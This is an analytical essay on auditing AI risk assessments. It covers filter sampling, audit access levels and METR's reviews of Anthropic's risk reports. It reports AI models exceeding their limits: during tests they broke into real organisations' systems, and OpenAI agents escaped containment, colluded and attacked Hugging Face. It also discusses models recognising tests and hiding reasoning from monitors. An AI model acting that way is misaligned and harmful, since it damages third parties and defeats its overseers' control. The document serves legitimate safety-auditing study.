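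Near misses are more informative because they are more frequent. Suppose the river comes within a hand's breadth of the hospital's wall ten times as often as it floods the basement. The yearly chance of a near miss is then 1 in 100 if the hospital is right and 1 in 5 if the auditor is right. The probability of ten years without a near miss is 0.90 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, a ratio of more than eight to one. The auditor still needs a reason to believe that near misses are ten times as frequent as floods, and the hospital needs to have recorded its near misses.

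The auditor can also look for disagreement that a single score hides. In the warfarin study, the SWIFT group chose three risks as the most important. The other group listed two of them but rated neither as high. Potts and colleagues also mention research in which a team's agreed severity ratings differed from the average of its members' individual ratings. An auditor can therefore ask each expert to rate a hazard before the group discusses it. If half the experts rate it above the threshold for action and half below, an agreed score below the threshold is a weak reason to do nothing.

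If the score comes from a detailed calculation, the auditor can check the calculation for known kinds of mistake. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, by Rae, Alexander and McDermid, compiles the flaws that researchers and peer reviewers have found in quantitative risk assessments. The paper points out that distinguishing good assessments from bad ones, as defenders of quantitative assessment often do, helps only if there is a reliable way to find the flaws in a particular assessment.

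Assumptions are easier to test than likelihoods, as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within three seconds showed. At an AI developer, a low score often depends on the claim that a model can't do something dangerous, such as plan the production of a virus. An auditor can repeat the developer's tests, or run different ones on a version of the model without safeguards. If the model succeeds, the assumption is wrong and the score is probably too low. If it fails, the auditor has learned less, because someone with more skill or time might still get it to succeed.

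Auditors can detect many Underscored hazards, particularly those whose scores depend on a claim about how people or machines behave today. They can do little to check a likelihood that depends on how often terrorists will try to make a weapon, and a tenfold error in that estimate could matter more than anything they can test.

### Sampling a safeguard

Suppose an AI developer uses a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. Because of a configuration error, the filter is off for 1% of the traffic. An auditor selects 300 requests at random and checks in the logs whether the filter ran on each one. The probability that it ran on all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding the error.

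This works just as well for a million requests as for a billion. For smaller gaps, the number of requests needed is about 3 divided by the share of traffic affected, so a gap of 0.1% needs about 3,000. An auditor could check that many quickly with a program, whereas checking a 1-in-1,000 flood estimate against the record could take more than a century.

The calculation fails if the affected traffic is not in the logs that the auditor samples. The filter might be missing from a tool that only staff use, or from copies of the model that another company hosts, and three million samples of public traffic would not reveal this. The auditor first needs a list of every route by which people or programs can reach the model, and should check it against independent evidence, such as records of which computers the developer is running. That list, like a register, can have gaps. Finding an Unmitigated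 hazard may therefore require a reference list too, contrary to the simple argument.

Timing can spoil the sample in a similar way. A filter that is off for 1% of a year might be off for three or four consecutive days. If the auditor takes all 300 requests from one randomly chosen day, the chance of finding the failure is about 1%, not 95%. The sample has to cover the whole period.

A clean sample also doesn't rule out a gap. If the filter examined all 300 sampled requests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it skips less than about 1% of requests. For a service with a billion requests a day, that could still leave nearly 10 million unfiltered. This may be acceptable for a filter that removes swear words, but it is much less so when someone who wants a weapon can try one route after another until something gets through.

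An auditor can tell from the logs that the filter ran, but not whether it would have stopped a determined attacker. To find that out, the auditor has to attack the filter, just as the hospital's auditor has to cut the mains supply to test the generators.

### The Royal Academy of Engineering's review

In January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the British Cabinet Office unit that produced the National Security Risk Assessment, a risk register, asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to audit the method behind the 2019 edition. According to the Academy's *Building resilience*, the reviewers interviewed people responsible for major risks in government and industry, and developed 17 case studies of how other organisations assess risk.

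Most of the weaknesses the Academy reported could lead to Underscored hazards. Confidence in the likelihoods varied widely, and was higher for hazards with long records, such as floods, than for deliberate attacks or rare events such as pandemic flu. Relying on one worst-case scenario could hide other versions of a hazard that were more likely or needed a different response. The Academy also wanted officials to state any mitigation they had assumed when estimating harm. The 2019 entry for new infectious diseases relied on one worst-case scenario and omitted the mitigation assumed in its estimate of harm.

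The report also reproduces the severity scale from the 2020 public register. The top level for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 1,100 people and a flu pandemic that killed 820,000 would have received the same rating for deaths. The invented national register had the same fault.

The Academy made 13 recommendations. Several would make Absent hazards easier to find, including those to involve more outside experts, review how much of the assessment needed to be secret, and build the capacity to identify emerging risks. Others could help with Unmitigated hazards, for example by connecting decisions to how prepared the country was. But the Academy did not name a missing hazard or a particular safeguard that was not working in any of its recommendations. The reviewers had been asked about the method, and such a review is best at finding flaws in how people choose scenarios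 and scores. The ranking in the simple argument therefore applies only to auditors who can test safeguards. For those who mainly review methods, Underscored hazards may be the easiest to find.

The review began after Covid-19 had exposed some of these faults, so it can't show that the same engineers would have noticed them in 2019. There is some reason to doubt that they would have, because the 2019 process already had independent expert groups challenge the assessments, and the mild scenario for new diseases remained.

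### The access each test needs

An auditor needs only one document to compare a hazard list with a reference list, but sampling a safeguard requires logs, an inventory of systems and usually some help from staff. Unmitigated hazards are therefore the easiest type to detect with full access, and among the hardest with little access.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent testing of AI. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, evaluators must be able to put open-ended queries to the model and should ideally see its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how they present the results.

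SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got past these safeguards. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. Developers can ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable results.

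These conditions are well suited to testing whether a hazard is Underscored because the developer has underestimated its model, but they are less useful for finding Unmitigated hazards. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that AEF-1 covers access to systems, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard in full without learning that a repair was two years overdue.

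*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. In an AAL-1 audit, which usually takes a few weeks, the auditors query several versions of a model, read some internal documents and otherwise rely mostly on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but they can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe.

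At AAL-2, auditors spend months at the company. They see samples of logs, records of past incidents and part of the model's internal workings, interview staff from several departments, and repeat some of the company's own tests. This is enough to find careless safety work and selective reporting of good results in the areas they examine. They can still miss problems in systems they did not sample, as the missing filter illustrates.

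At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision over several years. AAL-4 adds measures against deliberate deception, such as short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet.

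The tests and the access they need compare as follows:

| Type | Test | What the auditor needs | Does AEF-1 provide it? | Lowest suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Compare the register with a reference list | The full register, and preferably past incidents and near misses | In part | AAL-1 for the list, AAL-2 for the incidents |
| Underscored | Test the assumptions behind a score | The reasons for the score and a model without safeguards | Largely | AAL-1 for the auditor's own tests, AAL-2 to repeat the developer's |
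| Unmitigated | Sample the safeguard and try to defeat it | Logs, an inventory of systems, repair records and staff | Only for safeguards that queries can reach | AAL-2 for sampled systems, AAL-3 for all of them |

The levels in the last column are approximate, because Brundage and colleagues did not design them around the three types.

Some developers have begun to allow deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluators working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The testing organisation METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more. The paper recommends that embedded evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its own AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models pursue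 the intended goals.

Embedded evaluators might also discover an Absent hazard without a reference list. After months in an office, an evaluator may overhear that a team has given an agent new permissions and realise that nobody has considered what could go wrong. This is an exception to the fourth premise, but finding a hazard this way depends on luck and the evaluator's imagination, and it doesn't show how many others remain.

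According to Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would give the European Commission more access when it evaluates a model, including to the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's requirements, including the duty to publish a safety framework. Such an audit might detect that a developer never built a safeguard it promised, but could easily miss a hazard that neither the law nor the framework covers.

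### Auditors may share the developer's blind spots

People who audit AI developers often have similar training to the people they audit, read the same papers and use the same tests. Some have worked for the developers. If everyone in the field overlooks a hazard, as seismologists did before the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a second opinion from the same field will not reveal it. The two groups at the warfarin service, for example, overlooked the same kind of hazard.

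Dependence on a developer can narrow an audit even when the auditor thinks differently from the developer. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI. When a project's leaders designed the evaluation but did not control the computers, funding or model access it needed, they never achieved more than partial independence. Similarly, the British government, in its reply to a parliamentary committee, called the Royal Academy's work a "semi-independent review". The government had commissioned the work, and much of the assessment was classified.

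How much shared beliefs weaken an audit depends on the type of failure. They hardly affect a random sample of 300 requests once the auditor has a complete list of routes, because the sample does not depend on what the auditor finds plausible. They matter more for scores, because two experts can make the same mistake about how long an amateur would need a model's help. They matter most for Absent hazards, because the auditor checks the register against their own list of hazards.

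Developers can reduce the problem by choosing auditors who draw on different sources. For an AI model, they might add a hospital laboratory manager, a fraud investigator and an insurer to a team of machine-learning researchers. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims or add independent methods. Assessors who confirm claims accept most of the developer's choices about what to test, so they are less likely to uncover a blind spot. Confirmation also costs less, so a company under pressure to release a model may prefer it.

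None of this can reveal a hazard that everyone has missed. Auditors can report which sources they used and which hazards their list added, but they should not certify that a register is complete.

### Detection without correction

An audit finding is in effect another register entry, and managers can leave it Unmitigated like any other. BP's auditors warned about overdue safety work at Texas City before the refinery exploded. At North Hyde, a 2022 review found the fire suppression system out of order almost three years before the fire.

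If auditors have a 95% chance of finding a broken safeguard, and the company repairs half of what they report before it causes harm, the audit prevents 47.5% of such failures. Doubling the sample to 600 requests would raise the chance of detection to 99.8%, but the share prevented only to 49.9%. Persuading the company to repair 80% of the findings from the original sample would raise the share prevented to 76%. Money for auditing may therefore be better spent on a return visit than on a larger sample.

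Charnock and colleagues recommend several ways to make findings harder to ignore. The company would make a senior employee accountable for the response and publish a plan stating which recommendations it intends to adopt. Evaluators would report publicly at least every three months and list the recommendations the company had not yet addressed. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, eventually to the government.

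Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter rule for one kind of finding. Their auditors would ask researchers to explain, without help from AI, work that AI had done for them. If the researchers could not, development of that piece of work would stop until they could. A rule like this forces the company to act before it can continue, but it also gives the company a strong reason to argue with the auditor or hire a more lenient one.

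The likely response also depends on the type of failure. An Unmitigated hazard usually has an obvious fix, and the auditor can repeat the test afterwards to see whether the fix worked. Experts are likely to debate a finding that a hazard is Underscored, and the risk can remain while they do. Adding an Absent hazard to a register takes minutes, but a manager can then give it a low score and do nothing else.

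The British government responded fairly well to the Royal Academy. It applied many of the Academy's recommendations in its next assessment, and the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) reports that the findings also influenced the 2023 edition. But the Academy had also recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, and officials had still not finished that work in July 2025, even after a pandemic and during a public inquiry. An AI developer that has not had a disaster would have less reason to finish such work quickly.

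## What outside reviews of AI developers have found and missed

If the argument about audits is right, reviewers who mainly read documents should be good at finding badly supported scores and poor at finding broken safeguards. Anthropic's record partly tests this. The research group METR published five reviews of the company's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026. During 2026, Anthropic disclosed several failures that METR's earlier reviews had not found.

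### METR's five reviews of Anthropic

METR spent two months reviewing the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Its reviewers read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report, a critique of it by another Anthropic team and some test data. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who had not seen its answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, though one volunteer is a weak check. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

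METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) took about three weeks and covered Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers again saw the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. Anthropic could veto publication, but the only change it obtained was vaguer wording on one minor point. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models automating research. The reviewers accepted the "very low" rating but not the argument for it. They would probably have disagreed with the rating if they had relied only on the report's evidence. Later evidence persuaded them, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that it had automated any important field.

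The October 2026 review had the least access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to make models behave well. Anthropic could have vetoed this review too, but it removed nothing.

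That month Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks. It also gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to Akinai's Japanese-language *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

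METR therefore agreed with the overall rating all five times. That isn't evidence of leniency, because the ratings may well have been right. But a reader who looked only at the conclusions would miss most of what the reviewers found. Sorted by the type of failure each could lead to, their main findings were:

| Type | Findings |
|---|---|
| Absent | Little attention to a model steering safety research in the wrong direction (October 2025); a missing assumption about other developers' use of Claude (March 2026); no scenario for a large acceleration of research before full automation (May 2026) |
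| Underscored | Models may recognise tests and behave differently in them (October 2025 and March 2026); heavy reliance on a survey of 16 staff (March and May 2026); methods that might not detect a higher risk (October 2026); a warning threshold that the models may have crossed (November 2026) |
| Unmitigated | Too little evidence that monitors work (October 2025); monitoring of only a tenth of activity in one internal tool (March 2026); monitoring weaker than public evidence suggested (October 2026) |

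These are weaknesses in an assessment, not disasters, so the failure types describe what could have gone wrong. Some classifications are debatable, as they were for Covid-19.

### What the reviewers found by reading and asking

The survey of 16 staff is the clearest case of a weakly supported score. Anthropic reported that all 16 answered "no" when asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but METR pointed out in March that three had at first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but following up only with people who gave the worrying answer can also pressure them.

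In May, METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a "no". Even without these problems, 16 people is a small sample. If they had been chosen at random from Anthropic's technical staff, a genuine zero out of 16 would still be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing.

Testing models directly can understate the risk, because a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR calls this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a model hiding bad intentions would probably reveal them in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might learn to recognise a test without writing anything down. Neither side could settle this by reading the model's reasoning, and METR recommended experiments.

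The omitted research scenario is closer to an Underscored hazard than an Absent one. Anthropic had listed automated research but asked mostly whether a model could do all the work, which made the hazard seem less likely than it is. If a model could not replace any researcher but made all of them five times as fast, the company could make two years' progress in under five months, and its register would still show that full automation was a long way off.

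Comparing old and new versions of a risk report also revealed deletions. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report stated that its conclusions assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with possibly weaker safeguards. The 2026 report dropped this assumption, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. The new report also listed eight sabotage pathways instead of nine, omitting leaks that sabotage the developer. METR agreed both times that low risk on the listed pathways meant low sabotage risk overall. Dropping the pathway may have been reasonable, but a deletion like this should be explained.

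Anthropic's August report contains eight claims about misalignment. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which no reviewer could confirm from the list alone.

The reviewers did less work on safeguards. In 2025 METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of misbehaviour by models, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers it decided that the examples were too unlike what the monitors were meant to detect. In March 2026 it recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of about 10%, and have people try to defeat the monitors. METR also learned through private questions that an automated check for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of the environments in which Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic's staff had looked at those environments and found nothing worse than in the rest, which reassured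 METR considerably.

### The filters that did not run

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in bioweapon filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

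A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would normally have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of the vendors' checks were weak.

The February Risk Report came out while the gap was open. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has corrected the report's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low.

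The Next Web does not report how Anthropic first discovered the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outside tip revealed another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. The Next Web's account does not connect the tip to the discovery of the missing filters.

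To look for misuse, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, go through every message that people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

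Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the search was not exhaustive. Up to about 9% of the red-teaming transcripts, or some 35, could contain something worrying even though the sample of 30 did not. The published figures also omit how many dangerous messages Sonnet 5 would have failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known dangerous messages among the real ones.

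A developer can reasonably raise a risk rating after finding no harm, because the rating covers what people could have done and the search covered only what they did. The hospital would likewise be right to raise its residual risk on discovering that its generators had been disconnected for a year, even if the river had stayed low throughout. Anthropic also concluded more broadly that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

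The case best fits Unmitigated. Anthropic had listed the hazard and recognised how serious it could be without safeguards, but relied on a safeguard that was off on one route to the model. That failure made the February rating too low. Someone who thinks each route needs its own register entry could class the case as Absent instead.

None of the outside reviews in METR's series covered this part of the assessment. The sabotage reports that METR reviewed in October 2025 and March 2026, both while the gap was open, left out misuse by people. METR's other reviews covered automated research and misalignment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is about the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Other outsiders may have attacked the filters through Anthropic's public products, but that would have revealed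 nothing about a platform where the filters did not run.

An auditor with more access could also have missed the gap, because a sample drawn from the filters' own records would have contained none of the affected exchanges. There were about 400,000 of these a day. If Anthropic's models handled a billion requests a day (an invented figure), that would be 0.04% of them, and a random sample of about 7,500 requests would have been enough to find the gap. To draw that sample, the auditor would first have needed a complete list of routes to the models.

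### Models under test that entered real systems

The failures that received the most attention in 2026 happened during safety tests. To test whether a model can break into computers, developers give it a simulated network to attack, usually with its normal safeguards against hacking turned off. In several of these tests, models attacked real organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

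In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

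Agents at OpenAI escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

The cases can be coded in the same way as the older disasters, although much of the information is missing:

| Incident | Was the hazard listed? | Rating beforehand | Safeguard that failed | Who noticed |
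|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests built by Anthropic's partner | The models' tendencies were in system cards, but a break-in during a test was not among the sabotage pathways | "Very low but not negligible" for sabotage in general | Isolation from the internet | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | The same tendencies were in system cards; AISI's own list is unknown | Unknown | Limits on what the model was supposed to do | AISI |
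| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown | Unknown | Isolation of the internal environment | An OpenAI team saw early signs but did not escalate them |

Anthropic's four incidents were Absent, and probably Out of scope, judging by its published sabotage reports. Those reports covered sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe, and breaking into a company to finish a test is bad but much less serious. If Anthropic's internal register included the isolation of test environments, the incidents would be Unmitigated. OpenAI's case looks Unmitigated too, because someone had evidently seen a need to contain the agents. AISI's case could be any of the three types.

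Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. It first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a critic's summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), but later retreated from this claim. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It noted that its system cards had already described both faults. In September it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

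The original explanation has some merit. A human security tester whose employer said a network was a training exercise would also attack it with a clear conscience, at least until something looked wrong. And the models could not have reached anyone without the misconfiguration.

AISI's test helps separate the two explanations because nothing was misconfigured, and the model still exceeded its instructions in about a fifth of the runs. At that rate, ten closely supervised trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. The trials would have been safer without a connection to the real internet, perhaps with imitation companies for the model to find. Boeing could have run the same kind of experiment to test its assumption about pilots.

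Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material to share with METR. It contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that detected only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

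The January incident also weakens an argument that METR made in March. The reviewers wrote that they would have been less confident in the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into a real system two months before, and apparently nobody knew. The break-in happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But the strength of the lack of known incidents as evidence depends on how thoroughly people looked for them, and METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

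There may have been earlier warnings. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at the security company Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, he complained that Anthropic had not answered. He also cited OpenAI's own report as acknowledging that a team there saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated the matter. As with the alerts before the attack on Ireland's health service, people had the evidence before they understood its importance.

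Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of security practices. After the incidents, it raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

### Where the results match the prediction

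METR's reviews fit the prediction fairly well. When the reviewers had mainly documents and answers to questions, they raised many doubts about scores but few about safeguards, and they never found that a particular safeguard was off. When METR could test safeguards directly, in an October 2026 pilot at OpenAI, it found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, which OpenAI says it has fixed (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

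The filter gap also fits, because finding it depended on that list of routes. The four break-ins are similar, because Anthropic's first search failed when its list of tests with internet access was incomplete. As far as is known, the search did not fail by misreading the transcripts it covered.

Better access did not improve scores as much. By November METR had far more information about automated research than in May, but much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning,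 so the value of the review depends on how far they trust METR.

Developers can also change the thresholds that determine how they respond to a score. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help to such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The change may have been justified, but an auditor who checked only whether a model had crossed the current threshold would not notice it.

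Questions from outside reviewers led developers to find more problems themselves than the simple argument about audits predicted. In 2025 Anthropic answered on METR's checklist that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of what people read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The fourth break-in came to light in much the same way, before METR had read the transcripts.

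It may therefore be worth requesting complete records even if the auditor has time to read only a few of them. This works only if the developer is honest and the request is specific. A developer can say yes to "Is your monitoring adequate?" without checking, but if it is asked for a list of every test in which a model could reach the internet, someone has to compile that list.

Anthropic also tried a reviewer that had extensive access but no independence. It let a copy of Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the misalignment section misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published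 them, but did not have time to address them fully. The criticisms were useful, and a reviewer with only the report could hardly have made them. Still, nobody should rely on a model's assessment of whether models like it can be trusted, and the model acknowledged this conflict of interest at the start of its review.

None of this shows that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, since a developer that looked less hard for problems, or published less, would have fewer known problems. Anthropic has repeatedly let METR review its assessments and has published embarrassing details. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists further disclosures from the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

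Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has also been uneven. METR's reviews covered two of the four threats in the company's risk reports, misalignment and automated research, but not the two concerning chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The trust had not asked for one when The Next Web described the filter gap in August.
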